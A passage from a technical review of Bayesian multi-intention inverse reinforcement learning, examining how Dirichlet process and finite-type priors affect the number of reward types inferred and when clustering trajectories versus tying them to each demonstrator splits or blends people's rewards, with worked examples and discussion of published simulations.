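The usual reply to Miller and Harrison is to put a prior on α. *CliPS* (2026), which presents a method for identifying clusters in Bayesian mixtures, treats this as a condition for using a Dirichlet process mixture to estimate the number of clusters. Ascolani and colleagues prove that such a prior can restore consistency. If the dataset grows but still contains the same few clusters, the posterior for α moves towards 0, which lowers the weight on each extra cluster.

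Their theorem covers only location families with bounded support, though, and when there are several components, they must be so far apart that no observation could come from two of them. The softmax likelihood gives every action some probability under every reward, so any trajectory could come from any type. The theorem also requires the likelihood to be exactly right, and Ascolani and colleagues think even a small error would probably make the number of clusters diverge.

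The correction is also slow, because the weight on one spare cluster falls as 1/log n. Halving it means squaring the number of items, for instance from 200 to 40,000. This may explain why small extra clusters still appeared in a simulation in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015), and why the posterior on the number of clusters did not seem to concentrate. The simulation used an exponential prior with mean 1 on α and up to 1,000 points from a mixture of three normal distributions.

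A prior on α is useful whether the model clusters trajectories or demonstrators, because it lets the data correct a poor initial guess. It does not make the trajectory-level model treat one person's trajectories as connected, since the same learned α applies to two trajectories from one person and two from different people. Suppose 200 trajectories clearly fall into three types. The probability of three types is highest when α is about 0.37, and at that value one person's ten trajectories all share a type with probability 0.38.

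### A prior on a finite number of types

The other reply is to assume that the population has a finite number of types, L, whether or not they all appear in the data, and to put a prior on L. Miller and Harrison show that this model has a seating rule much like that of the restaurant process. An item joins type k with probability proportional to nₖ + γ, where γ controls how even the types' shares are, and opens a new type with probability proportional to γVₙ(K + 1)/Vₙ(K). The coefficients Vₙ depend on the prior for L and take little time to compute. An analyst can therefore adapt a Dirichlet process sampler by changing two quantities. For a tied model, nₖ again becomes the number of people Nₖ. Miller and Harrison found that a sampler that moves one item at a time mixes more slowly under this prior, and they used split-merge moves to compensate.

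The expected type count no longer grows without limit. With γ = 1 and a given L, it is

E[K] = Ln/(L + n − 1)

For L = 4, this gives 3.5 expected types with 20 people and 3.9 with 200 trajectories, so the choice of unit hardly affects the expected count. But the chance that one person's ten trajectories all share a type is only 1.4%, compared with 10% under the Dirichlet process at α = 1.

The chance falls because the finite model makes types of similar size more probable. Suppose 200 items form two types. The probability that the smaller type has at most 20 items is 63% under the Dirichlet process and 20% under the finite model with γ = 1. The finite model therefore makes tiny extra types less likely, but it also makes it less likely that ten trajectories are all assigned to the same type. An analyst who chooses it to get a better count has more reason than under the Dirichlet process to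 tie each demonstrator's trajectories to one type, at least if people mostly keep to one reward.

With a correct likelihood, the posterior concentrates on the true number of types under very general conditions, a result that Miller and Harrison credit to Nobile. When the likelihood is slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number can go to 0 as data accumulate. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) show in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that this happens if no finite mixture in the model matches the data exactly but mixtures with more and more components come arbitrarily close. The posterior may seem settled on one number for a given dataset, then settle on a higher number when more data arrive. If the analyst caps the number of components, the posterior typically concentrates on the cap.

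Their theorem also requires that two different mixtures never produce the same distribution of data. That condition fails when there are only finitely many possible trajectories, so the theorem does not strictly cover the models here. I still expect the problem to occur, since nobody's choices follow the softmax rule exactly.

 

With a misfit of this kind, trajectory-level clustering can keep adding types as more trajectories are recorded from the same 20 people. Tying each person's trajectories together limits the number of types to the number of people, although two people with the same reward may still be assigned to different types.

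### What simulations with known types found

Bighashdel and colleagues varied α in a trajectory-level model, using 16 demonstrations of each of three true reward functions, and repeated every experiment in six random environments. The number of inferred types rose with α, and the learned rewards worked best with α between 0.5 and 1. For 48 trajectories, the formula above gives an expected count of 2.9 types at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1. The prior was therefore already close to the true count of three at the best settings, which may have helped, especially if the trajectories had only eight steps, as in most of their environments.

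Katupilla and Lakshminath used longer trajectories and a much wider range of α. Their environment was a ten-by-ten grid with coloured objects. One reward favoured cells near red objects and penalised cells near blue ones, and the other did the opposite. Each reward produced ten trajectories of 20 steps. The table shows the sampler's count after 300 sweeps next to the expected count from the formula.

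| α | Expected types under the prior | Types found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 4 | 0.55 |

The expected number of types triples from the top of the table to the bottom, while the inferred number rises only from three to four. This is weak evidence that α hardly matters, because all five runs used the same random seed. The first three also had identical errors in the reward weights, so those three probably reached the same clustering in the same way. The main run had the correct two types by 500 sweeps, so the extra types at 300 are probably there because the sampler had not finished. Another run scored 0.80 after only 100 sweeps, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

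The 500-sweep run shows how far behaviour can outweigh the prior. At α = 5, the prior probability that ten given trajectories all share a type is 1 in 2,002, yet the sampler grouped all ten trajectories from each reward together.

Katupilla and Lakshminath then added a third reward, which favoured cells near black objects, and ten more trajectories. They report finding three types in all runs, but the adjusted Rand index was only 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another. Setting α to 5, 8, 10 or 15 did not improve on the 0.58. The first grid contained no blue objects, so the reward for seeking blue reduced to avoiding red, and the resulting trajectories overlapped heavily with those of the third type. The second grid had all three colours, but the trajectories still overlapped. They report that on this grid the sampler found three types between sweeps 150 and 250 and then repeatedly merged two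 of them, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about all runs. Even when the number of types was right, many trajectories were assigned to the wrong type, so a correct K is weak evidence that the types are correct.

These experiments use very few seeds and grids, and none of the trajectories is labeled with the person who supplied it. If two people had supplied ten trajectories each in the two-type experiment, a tied model could not have inferred more than two types.

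## When one person is split into several types

A trajectory-level model can divide one person's trajectories between types in two ways, and only one of them changes the type count. The model may assign some of the trajectories to a type that other people really follow. For example, a driver who usually avoids tolls may make one trip that looks like the trips of drivers who don't mind them. The driver becomes a split demonstrator, but K stays the same. The model may also create a new type for an unusual trajectory. If that type matches no distinct reward function in the population, it is a spurious type, and K is one too high.

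A trip needs very little evidence to join an existing type, and more to open a new one. Suppose nine of a driver's ten trips form one type, and 90 trips by other people form another. If the tenth trip fits both types' rewards equally well, it is ten times as likely to join the other people's trips as the driver's own, because the model weights each type by its number of trips and doesn't use the driver's identity.

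### When a trajectory opens its own type

Take a trajectory τ that shares a type with n others. Let p(τ|others) be its probability averaged over the rewards that remain plausible after seeing those n trajectories, and let h(τ) be its probability averaged over the whole reward prior H. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, gives the label probabilities in this averaged form:

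P(stay) ∝ n p(τ|others)

P(new type) ∝ α h(τ)

A new type is therefore more probable than staying when α h(τ) > n p(τ|others). Taking logarithms,

ln h(τ) − ln p(τ|others) > ln(n/α)

The left side is the trajectory's gain in log marginal likelihood under a fresh reward, measured in nats. Each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. With n = 9 and α = 1, the threshold is ln 9, or 2.2 nats. Over 40 steps, that is about 0.055 nats per step, roughly the gain from predicting each observed action with probability 52.8% instead of 50%.

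Since n counts everyone's trajectories, the threshold depends on how common the person's reward is. If 20 people with ten trajectories each all share a type, n is 199 and the threshold is 5.3 nats. For someone with an unusual reward and only three trajectories, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.69 nats. People with rare rewards and few recordings are therefore most at risk of being split, and they may be the very people an analyst hopes to discover.

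A trajectory below the threshold can still be assigned its own type in some of the sampler's sweeps. If α = 1 and a new reward has no advantage, this happens in 1/(n + 1) of sweeps, or 10% for n = 9.

### The penalty for averaging over rewards

h(τ) is the probability of the trajectory averaged over rewards drawn from H, and most of those rewards explain the trajectory badly. This makes an advantage of 0.055 nats per step harder to find. It would be easy to find if h(τ) were the probability under the best-fitting reward, because almost any trajectory fits a reward chosen for it better than one chosen for a group.

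*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) writes such an average as the maximum likelihood times an Occam factor W between 0 and 1. With one adjustable parameter, W is the width of the range of values that fit the data divided by the width of the prior (*Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection*, 2014). With several parameters, W is a ratio of volumes, so each additional parameter that the data constrain makes it smaller.

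For example, suppose a person faces the same choice between two actions at each of 40 steps, and nine earlier trajectories have established that this person takes the first action 70% of the time. Under a new reward, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand. In the tenth trajectory, the person takes the first action only 20 times. The best-fitting rate, 50%, fits this trajectory better than 70% does by 3.5 nats, well over the threshold of 2.2. But averaging over all the rates reduces that advantage by 1.6 nats (W = 0.19) to 1.9, which is below the threshold, so the trajectory will more probably stay with the other nine. A new type would be the better explanation only if the trajectory contained 19 or fewer first actions, or 36 or more.

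Choi and Kim's simulated highway driving task had six reward weights. If one trajectory reduced the uncertainty about all six by the same proportion as in this example, the penalty would be 9.8 nats. The best-fitting reward would then have to fit the trajectory better than the existing type's reward by 12 nats, or 0.30 nats per step, before the trajectory moved to a new type.

The penalty grows slowly as trajectories get longer. The range of plausible values for a weight narrows roughly as one over the square root of the number of informative steps, so quadrupling the length adds about 0.7 nats per weight to the penalty. But a real difference in reward adds evidence in proportion to the length, so long trajectories should make real differences easier to tell from accidental ones.

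A vague prior on rewards therefore also discourages new types. Doubling the prior standard deviation of all six weights can lower h(τ) by a factor of up to 64, which has the same effect on this comparison as dividing α by the same factor. The choice of H may therefore matter more than the choice of α, even if an analyst tunes α carefully and leaves H at the software's default.

Splitting off several trajectories together carries a smaller penalty per trajectory than splitting off one alone. By the formula for the probability of a grouping, dividing ten trajectories into five and five at α = 1 lowers the prior probability by a factor of 630, or 6.4 nats. Spread over the 200 steps in one half, that is 0.032 nats per step, and the five trajectories share one averaging penalty. A recurring difference can therefore justify a split with less evidence per step than a difference that appears in only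 one trajectory.

Markov's inequality limits how often a trajectory will leave a type it belongs to. If the model is correct, h(τ)/p(τ|others) averages 1 over the trajectories that the type predicts, so it can exceed n/α in at most a fraction α/n of cases, which is 11% for n = 9. In the two-action example, the actual chance is about 0.5%. If a model opens spurious types much more often than this, chance alone probably doesn't explain them.

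### Causes of splitting and their signs

**Short trajectories.** When a trajectory contains few informative choices, h(τ) and p(τ|others) are nearly equal, and the prior determines the label. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives the example of routes to three destinations that follow the same road up to the first exit. A recording that stopped before the exit would contain no evidence about where the driver was going. Choi and Kim found a similar problem on a small grid world when they had only a few trajectories per reward function. Their method clustered poorly, and its learned rewards were about as bad as those from analysing each trajectory separately.

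These splits are unstable, and the trajectories that end up in clusters of their own change from sweep to sweep. Miller and Harrison show a typical sample from a mixture with four true components. The sample has two tiny clusters alongside the four large ones. Many researchers leave such clusters out of the count, although Miller and Harrison considered it an open question whether this gives a consistent estimate. Rajasekaran and colleagues added a resampling step to their method to avoid generating too many unlikely clusters.

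A summary clustering can also remove small extra clusters, but whether it does depends on the summary used. In simulations by Chaumeny and colleagues, summaries based on which pairs of items belong together tended to create small clusters where components overlapped. Summaries based on variation of information, which measures how much uncertainty remains about an item's group in one clustering once its group in the other is known, corrected for these clusters. None of these remedies will bring a person's trajectories back into one type if they have been split among several large types.

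Trajectories that start in different states can reveal different parts of one reward. Suppose a courier cycles in the city on some days and in the hills on others. The city trips show how much the courier minds traffic lights, and the hill trips show how much the courier minds climbing. If the city trips give no information about the climbing weight, and the hill trips give none about the traffic-light weight, a hill trip is exactly as probable under a newly drawn reward as under the reward learned from the city trips. The behaviour is then no evidence for or against a shared type.

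If other people's hill trips have already formed a type with a similar dislike of climbing, the courier's hill trip will tend to join it, because it fits that type without the averaging penalty. The courier is then split between a city type and a hill type despite wanting the same thing every day.

Choi and Kim's grid world could have produced such a split. Its 64 cells formed 16 regions, each with its own feature, and on average only about three of these features affected a given agent's reward. Starting cells were random, so two 40-step trajectories from one agent could have passed through different rewarding regions. An environment can also lack some of the features that a reward depends on. Only one of the 20 random grids that Katupilla and Lakshminath searched contained all three of the colours that their reward types favoured.

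When this is the cause, the labels correlate more strongly with the starting point or the environment than with the person. The types' rewards also differ mainly in the weights on features that never appear in one type's trajectories, and that type's posterior for those weights will be nearly as wide as the prior.

**A badly set β.** If a person is careful on some days and careless on others, one value of β cannot fit both. Between two actions whose Q* values differ by 1, a single slip lowers the log-likelihood by 5.0 nats at β = 5 but only 1.3 at β = 1, so a few unexpected slips can easily exceed the threshold. Scaling the reward down has the same effect as lowering β, so the careless trajectories will form a type whose weights are proportional to the careful type's but smaller, which is the sign of this problem. Cai and colleagues proved for finite mixtures that a slight misfit, such as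 a wrong β, can keep adding components as data accumulate.

Some people do follow different rewards on different occasions, and a model that clusters trajectories is working correctly when it separates those occasions. Such a split should reappear when the model is rerun, and the evidence for it should grow as trajectories get longer. The two rewards should also differ on features that occur in both sets of trajectories.

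A change partway through a trajectory is harder to recognise, because a model with one label per trajectory must fit a single reward to both halves. That reward may match no existing type, leading the model to add a spurious one. In such a trajectory, the evidence against the old type begins abruptly at some step. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns intentions to individual time steps instead, using a learned function that weights each intention by what the demonstrator observes at that step.

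**Sampler faults.** The posterior may favour one type for a person while the chain stays stuck at two. *Adaptive Reconfiguration Moves for Dirichlet Mixtures* (2014) notes that samplers moving one item at a time can also get stuck with too few clusters. Jain and Neal (2007) say in *Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model* that the risk of getting stuck is greatest when components are close together or overlap.

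One of Katupilla and Lakshminath's runs shows how hard this is to spot. It still had three types after 300 sweeps, whereas their main run had settled on the correct two by about 250. The chain must have mixed trajectories from different rewards, although an analyst might guess that it had only divided one true type in two. Even the worst such division, ten trajectories into five and five, would give an adjusted Rand index of 0.73, above the run's 0.46.

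Their parallel software caused a different kind of split, in which the types had almost identical weights. Each processor updated the weights separately, and the program treated two types as the same only if every weight agreed to within a millionth. With 16 processors, the adjusted Rand index fell to 0.035, while the error in the learned rewards hardly changed. Near-identical types are a sign of a software fault, or at least of a difference too small to matter.

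Comparing runs with different starting points can also reveal a sampler problem. *Sampling from Dirichlet process mixture models with unknown concentration parameter* (2013) recommends starting with more clusters than expected, because chains have difficulty adding clusters when the signal is weak. But some of the initial splits may survive. If a person is split in runs that start with many types but not in runs that start with one, at least one set of runs has not converged.

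Some mistakes in the sampler hide splits. Neal warns against replacing the parameters of a type that has only one item with a fresh draw from the prior before deciding where the item goes. A fresh draw seldom fits the item, so a good new type tends to disappear at the next update, and the chain samples from the wrong distribution.

### Four players of *Mario Bros*

Choi and Kim's video game experiment contains both kinds of split. Four people played three games each, and all of them tried to reach the end of the level. The expert was good at collecting coins and killing enemies, the coin collector avoided killing enemies, the enemy killer avoided coins, and the speedy player avoided both.

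The reward had eight yes-or-no features, which recorded whether Mario finished the level, died, killed an enemy, collected a coin, took damage, faced a wall, moved right or moved left. The game has too many states to compute Q*, so Choi and Kim used an inverse reinforcement learning method that needs only a simulator.

For each type, the table shows the games the model assigned to it and the two weights Choi and Kim report. To check what the rewards meant in practice, they had a computer player follow each one through 20 random levels. The last two columns give its average results.

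| Type | Games | Weight on killing | Weight on coins | Enemies killed | Coins collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert 1–3, coin collector 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 21.60 |
| 2 | Coin collector 2–3 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 21.55 |
| 3 | Enemy killer 1–2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.80 | 7.55 |
| 4 | Enemy killer 3 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.90 | 7.85 |
| 5 | Speedy player 1–3 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 6.75 |

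The model assigned the coin collector's first game to the expert's type. It put the enemy killer's third game in a type of its own, which is why it found five types for four players. Types 3 and 4 both favour killing enemies and avoiding coins, whereas every other pair of types differs in the sign of at least one weight. Type 4 therefore looks spurious, although there could be a real difference in the six weights that Choi and Kim left out.

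Choi and Kim say their method was "incorrect on only one trajectory", meaning the coin collector's first game. They evidently counted a game as wrong only if it joined another player's type, so a model that put all twelve games in separate types would make no errors by that standard. The error they counted did not change K, because the coin collector's other two games still formed a type. K rose from four to five because of a split they did not count.

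The prior did little to prevent this result. The correct grouping has four types of three games, with prior weight α⁴ × (2!)⁴ = 16α⁴. The grouping the model found has types of four, two, two, one and three games, with weight α⁵ × 3! × 1! × 1! × 0! × 2! = 12α⁵. At α = 1 the prior favours the correct grouping by only 4 to 3, and for α above 4/3 it favours the wrong one.

This ratio combines two opposite effects. Moving the coin collector's first game to the expert's type turns two groups of three into groups of four and two, which the prior favours by 3 to 2, so the game could have moved even if it fitted the expert's reward slightly worse than the coin collector's. The prior disfavours separating the enemy killer's third game by 2 to 1 at α = 1. This is the splitting condition with n = 2, and its threshold is 0.69 nats for a whole game.

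Tying each player's games together would have ruled out both splits. Twelve games can be grouped in 4,213,597 ways, but four players can be grouped in only 15, none with more than four types. Tying would not have guaranteed four types, though. At α = 1, the prior gives the same probability to four separate players as to a grouping in which only the expert and the coin collector share a type. The choice between these would have depended on the combined evidence from the coin collector's three games. Two of those games favoured a separate type, so four types seems the most likely result, but strong enough evidence from the third could have outweighed them.

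The two misplaced games were probably unusual in some way. Choi and Kim also ran the earlier method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, with limits of four and eight clusters. Both times, it grouped the coin collector's first game with the expert's games and separated the enemy killer's third game from the other two. That method has no Dirichlet process prior, so the prior cannot be the whole explanation. The published results don't show why the enemy killer's third game was separated. The player may have wanted something different in that game, in which case tying would have produced a blended type. Or the level may have had coins that were hard to avoid, in which case different situations revealed different parts of one reward.

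Twelve games from four players, published in 2012 with a single set of labels, are weak evidence of how often people get split. The simulated highway data in the same paper are a little more informative, because each driver had one fixed reward. The averages given earlier, 3.3 types with a uniform prior on the weights and 3.1 with a normal prior, come from ten datasets. The reported standard errors suggest that three of the ten datasets probably had one extra type under the uniform prior, and one did under the normal prior. Spurious types therefore seem uncommon when the model is correct, even with three trajectories per driver. More trajectories per person create more chances for one to be assigned to a different type, although n also rises.

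### How newer methods define and score their clusters

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also label each trajectory separately, but they do not use rewards to form the clusters. Their method, CoMI-IRL, first trains a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers. The training pulls together two slightly altered encodings of the same trajectory and pushes apart those of different trajectories. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups in the resulting graph. It chooses the settings whose clusters change least when the settings are varied, and then learns a reward for each cluster. Nobody has to specify the number of clusters, but because the clusters are based on behaviour, two of them may well share a reward.

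Mone and colleagues saw this in one of their five simulated robot tasks, Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to one of six targets. They trained a policy for each target and recorded 100 demonstrations from each policy. CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters, splitting each policy's demonstrations in two by whether the elbow bent up or down.

They present this as a discovery about what the data contain, which is accurate as a description of behaviour. However, the true reward depends only on the distance between the tip and the target, so the elbow's position does not affect it. Twelve is therefore double the correct number of reward types.

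The split also made the learned rewards less accurate. Mone and colleagues measured each reward's distance from the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means equivalent. Rewards learned from a single elbow position had an average distance of 0.71, because they penalised the other position. Taking the higher of the two rewards in each pair reduced this to 0.54. Ess-InfoGAIL, a rival method that needs a few labelled demonstrations and a fixed number of types, had a distance of 0.62 with six types.

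If we treat each policy as a person, two of their three clustering scores detect when a person is split. The adjusted Rand index was 0.63 and the normalised mutual information was 0.84, where 1 means that each clustering fully determines the other. Dividing six groups of 100 exactly in half, with no other mistakes, would give 0.62 and 0.84, so splitting accounts for essentially the whole shortfall.

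However, the scores alone do not identify the fault. Ess-InfoGAIL with six types had a similar adjusted Rand index, 0.57, but it must have mixed different policies together, because six clusters that kept the six policies apart would have scored 1. The third score, the silhouette, compares how close each trajectory is to its own cluster and to the next nearest one. It needs no labels, so it can be used on real data, but it cannot detect a split. CoMI-IRL scored 0.87 on Reacher, near the maximum of 1, because the two elbow positions form well-separated clusters.

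Mone and colleagues also tested a nonparametric Bayesian method, which made the opposite error and found only one type in Reacher in every run. This result is weak evidence about the models discussed here, because the method labeled individual steps and left out planning. With planning, each iteration would have taken about 50 hours.

Other recent studies are even less likely to reveal a split person. Katupilla and Lakshminath score their clusters against the true reward behind each trajectory, which shows when a type has been divided between clusters, but their simulation includes no people. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman treat all the demonstrations as coming from an expert with several intentions, so dividing one person's demonstrations between types never counts as an error in itself.

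Detecting split people requires knowing who produced each trajectory and counting the people with trajectories in more than one type. In the *Mario Bros* experiment, two of the four people are split. Under the trajectory-level prior with α = 1, the expected number before observing any data is 2.7.

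## When tying a person to one type misleads

A tied model assigns all of a person's trajectories to one type, so one odd trajectory never creates a spurious type. But it also assumes that each person followed a single reward throughout the record. Economists have made this assumption for decades, for some good reasons.

### The case for permanent types

One of the best-known examples is Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin's 1997 model of young men's careers. *The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Heckman, 2021) explains it step by step. The data follow 1,373 white American men from age 16. Each year a man chooses between school, staying at home, blue-collar work, white-collar work and the military, considering how the choice will affect him up to age 65. Keane and Wolpin fixed the number of types at four. A type is a set of endowments at 16, including skill in each kind of work and how rewarding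 the man finds school and home. Each man knows his type, but the economist does not.

The probability of one man's career is

P(career) = Σₖ πₖ ∏ₐ P(choice at age a | type k)

where πₖ is the share of type k among men with the same schooling at 16. The sum stands outside the product, so one type covers the whole career. This is tying. If the sum stood inside the product, each man could have a new type every year, as in a trajectory-level model with one-year trajectories.

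The men's behaviour changes a great deal even though their types do not, because their circumstances change. They accumulate schooling and experience, which alter what each job pays, so a student who becomes an office worker need not have changed his preferences. This is perhaps the best argument for tying each person to one type, since an apparent change of aim is often a change of state, which a model with the right state variables can explain with one reward.

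Careers were also more persistent than Keane and Wolpin's first model predicted. Of the men in white-collar work one year, 67% were still in it the next, while the model predicted 46%. For school the figures were 70% and 55%. Keane and Wolpin then added the cost of finding a job, the loss of unused skills and other features, which raised the number of parameters from 50 to 83. None of this suggests that men switch types from year to year, but a career is harder to change than a driver's route, which can differ every morning.

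Ignoring lasting differences between people can also distort a model's other estimates. Singer and Heckman (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, found that estimates from models of durations, such as time spent unemployed, were very sensitive to the distribution the analyst assumed for unobserved differences. They developed a way to estimate this distribution from the data. For a sample of unemployed workers, the results agreed with standard theories of job search, while those of conventional methods did not.

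Evidence on everyday choices is more mixed. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019) argues that theories of how people form preferences justify modelling variation within a person as well as between people. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) also says that preferences depend on the situation and may evolve, but cites a 2021 comparison in which modelling this brought only a minor improvement.

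### People who change aims

A taxi driver's aim can change from one trip to the next. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, point out that a driver may take different routes between the same two places because one passenger wants to save money and another wants to save time. They analysed taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, from 2013 and 2014, on a map of 292,604 road segments. They fitted a nonparametric mixture to features of the trips, which suggested about three clusters, and then learned a reward for each.

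The taxi study reports that 85% to 90% of drivers seem to share a preference for higher speed limits, but its model labels trips, so the weights are shares of trips, not drivers. If 87% of trips are of the majority kind and passengers' requests arrive at random, only about 6% of drivers with 20 trips would have made only trips of that kind. Tying each driver to one type would not recover the passengers' different wishes either, because every driver's record would contain roughly the same mix of them.

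Onion sorters also switch between techniques. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* reports that researchers visiting a farm's processing line saw workers alternate between picking onions up to inspect them and rolling them over on the belt, which is faster but less accurate. The researchers then simulated a robot arm that used both techniques, with a different reward for each. The arm removed 4 of 12 blemished onions and no good ones when inspecting, and 8 of the 12 along with 4 good ones when rolling. The researchers' method, which clusters trajectories, found two rewards in most runs and one in a few. A model that tied each demonstrator to one type would have found one every time, since there was only one arm.

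In both cases, an analyst who included more information in the state might not need the second reward. A driver who takes whatever route the passenger asks for has one steady aim, pleasing passengers, and a model could represent it if the state included the request. A sorter may roll onions when the belt is full and inspect them when it is not. Whether a person counts as having changed aims therefore depends partly on what the analyst recorded.

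A richer state description can greatly increase the number of states, though. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* describes ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth of 127 locations, where they could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that has just drunk has a reason to leave the water port, but its location alone does not show that it has drunk. Tracking two locations at a time instead of one raises the number of states from 127 to 16,129. The model instead allows the reward to change from step to step, and fitting it revealed three aims, seeking water, going home and exploring. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports an earlier suggestion that fatigue, satiation and curiosity cause such changes in animals. Since a mouse can switch several times within one 500-step trajectory, clustering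 by trajectory would mix its aims almost as much as tying the mouse to one type.

### A population with two rewards and three kinds of people

In one example, 30 people each produce ten trajectories. Ten people always follow reward A, ten always follow reward B, and ten follow A in five trajectories and B in the other five. Each trajectory has ten steps, and every step offers the same two actions. A person takes the first action 90% of the time when following A and 10% of the time when following B.

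Trajectory-level clustering handles this population well. A typical trajectory favours its true reward over the other by 17.6 nats, so the model can sort the 300 trajectories into 150 of each type. It correctly finds two types, and it splits the trajectories of the ten people who follow both rewards between those types.

When each person is tied to one type, someone who follows both rewards has a record of about 50 first actions and 50 second actions. The log-probability of that record is −120.4 under either A or B. Under a new type, it is −71.4 if we average the probability over all rates of first actions, weighted equally. The new type therefore fits the record better by 49 nats. With α = 1 and ten people already in type A, an advantage of more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats, is enough to favor the new type over A. The other nine people with the same habits then join the new type.

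The tied model thus infers three types when only two rewards exist. The third is a blend whose reward is the same for both actions, although nobody in the population is ever indifferent between them. It also fits these people poorly. The log-probability of such a record is −69.3 under the blended reward and −32.5 if each trajectory has its correct label. After subtracting ln 2 for the choice of each of the ten labels, the separate labels are still better by 30 nats per person.

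The overcount gets worse if people mix the rewards in different proportions. Someone who follows A on eight of ten occasions takes the first action on 74 of 100 steps. The log-probability of that record is 8.1 nats higher under a new reward than under the closest of the three existing types, so the method would probably create a fourth type for this person. A population with only two rewards but many mixes could produce a long list of types.

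### A reward that predicts what the person never does

A blended reward can be misleading, not only vague. Suppose a driver cares only about speed on workdays and only about scenery at weekends. The fast road scores 1 for speed and 0 for scenery, the scenic road scores 0 for speed and 1 for scenery, and the ordinary road scores 0 on both. The driver's reward has a weight of 10 on the feature that matters that day and 0 on the other, and β is 1. Each choice is a one-off, so Q* equals the reward.

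The data contain choices between pairs of these roads, half made on workdays and half at weekends. The single softmax reward that best fits these choices has a weight of about 1.1 on each feature. Later, a middle road opens with a score of 0.6 on both features.

| Choice | Workdays | Weekends | Overall | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road over ordinary road | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
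| Scenic road over ordinary road | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Fast road over scenic road | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Middle road, with fast and scenic also open | 2% | 2% | 2% | 38% |

The blended reward reproduces the average of the choices in the data, so checking average behaviour would not reveal a problem. But it predicts that the driver will choose the middle road more often than either of the others, when the driver almost never takes it. If a town's drivers were all like this one, a middle road built because of this prediction would get little use.

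Recording the three-way choice does not necessarily help. If the data contained nothing else, the best-fitting weights would be −16.5 on both speed and scenery. The driver avoids the road that offers some of each, and equal weights can reproduce this only if both are negative. The fitted reward would then predict that the driver always prefers the ordinary road, which is neither fast nor scenic. A prior on the weights would make them less extreme, but the model would still infer one reward instead of two.

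### When tying finds too few types

Blending can lower the type count as well as raise it. Given informative trajectories and enough of them, trajectory-level clustering counts the distinct rewards in the data. Tying counts the distinct mixes of rewards that people follow, provided that the mixes lead to different average behaviour. The two counts can differ in either direction, as these populations with rewards A and B show:

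| Population | Trajectory-level count | Tied count |
|---|---|---|
| Half always A, half always B | 2 | 2 |
| A third always A, a third always B, a third half-and-half | 2 | 3 |
| Half always A, half half-and-half | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone half-and-half | 2 | 1 |

The last row resembles the taxi driver case. If every driver serves a similar mix of passengers, tying each driver to one type puts them all into a single blended type, and the results no longer show that passengers want different things. In the third row, both models find the correct number of types, but the tied model's second type is a blend of A and B instead of B itself.

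Tying can also merge people with very different preferences. Someone who is always indifferent between the two actions will take each about 50 times in 100 steps, and so will someone who alternates between A and B. The second person takes one of the actions about nine times in one trajectory and about once in the next, but the tied likelihood multiplies all the steps together, so it doesn't depend on how they are divided into trajectories.

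### Small differences in long records

Even when everyone has one fixed reward, tying can produce more and more types as records get longer. Suppose a person belongs to a type with n other people. Let d be the person's mean log advantage per trajectory, meaning how much better the person's own best reward explains a trajectory than the type's reward does, in nats. With D reward weights, the person will typically separate once

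m d > ln(n/α) + (D/2) ln m + c

where c depends on the reward prior and on how informative each trajectory is. The last two terms on the right are the penalty for averaging over a new reward. The left side grows in proportion to m and the right side only with its logarithm, so any d above zero is eventually enough.

For example, suppose 19 people share a type and take the first of two actions 70% of the time, while a twentieth person takes it slightly more often. Each trajectory has 40 steps. There is one adjustable parameter, every rate is equally likely beforehand, and α = 1.

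| Twentieth person's rate | Advantage per trajectory (nats) | Trajectories before the person separates |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.03 | 6 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 26 |
| 72% | 0.039 | about 190 |
| 71% | 0.0096 | about 840 |

A delivery company could easily have 840 trips for each courier, enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. If no two couriers behave exactly alike, the number of types would then climb towards the number of couriers. Lowering α only delays this. At α = 0.001, the person with a rate of 72% separates after about 380 trajectories instead of 190.

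Differences in carefulness between people have the same effect if the model uses a single β for everyone.

Chandra, Canale and Dunson (2020), in *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering*, studied a similar limit, where the number of items stays fixed while the number of measurements on each item grows. They give conditions under which the posterior puts either every item in its own cluster or all items in one. This holds for any clustering prior that gives every grouping some probability. In their normal mixtures, whatever the true structure was, every item got its own cluster when the clusters shared one covariance matrix, and all items fell into one cluster when each cluster had its own matrix. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) proves a similar result for yes-or-no data, which are closer to recorded choices.

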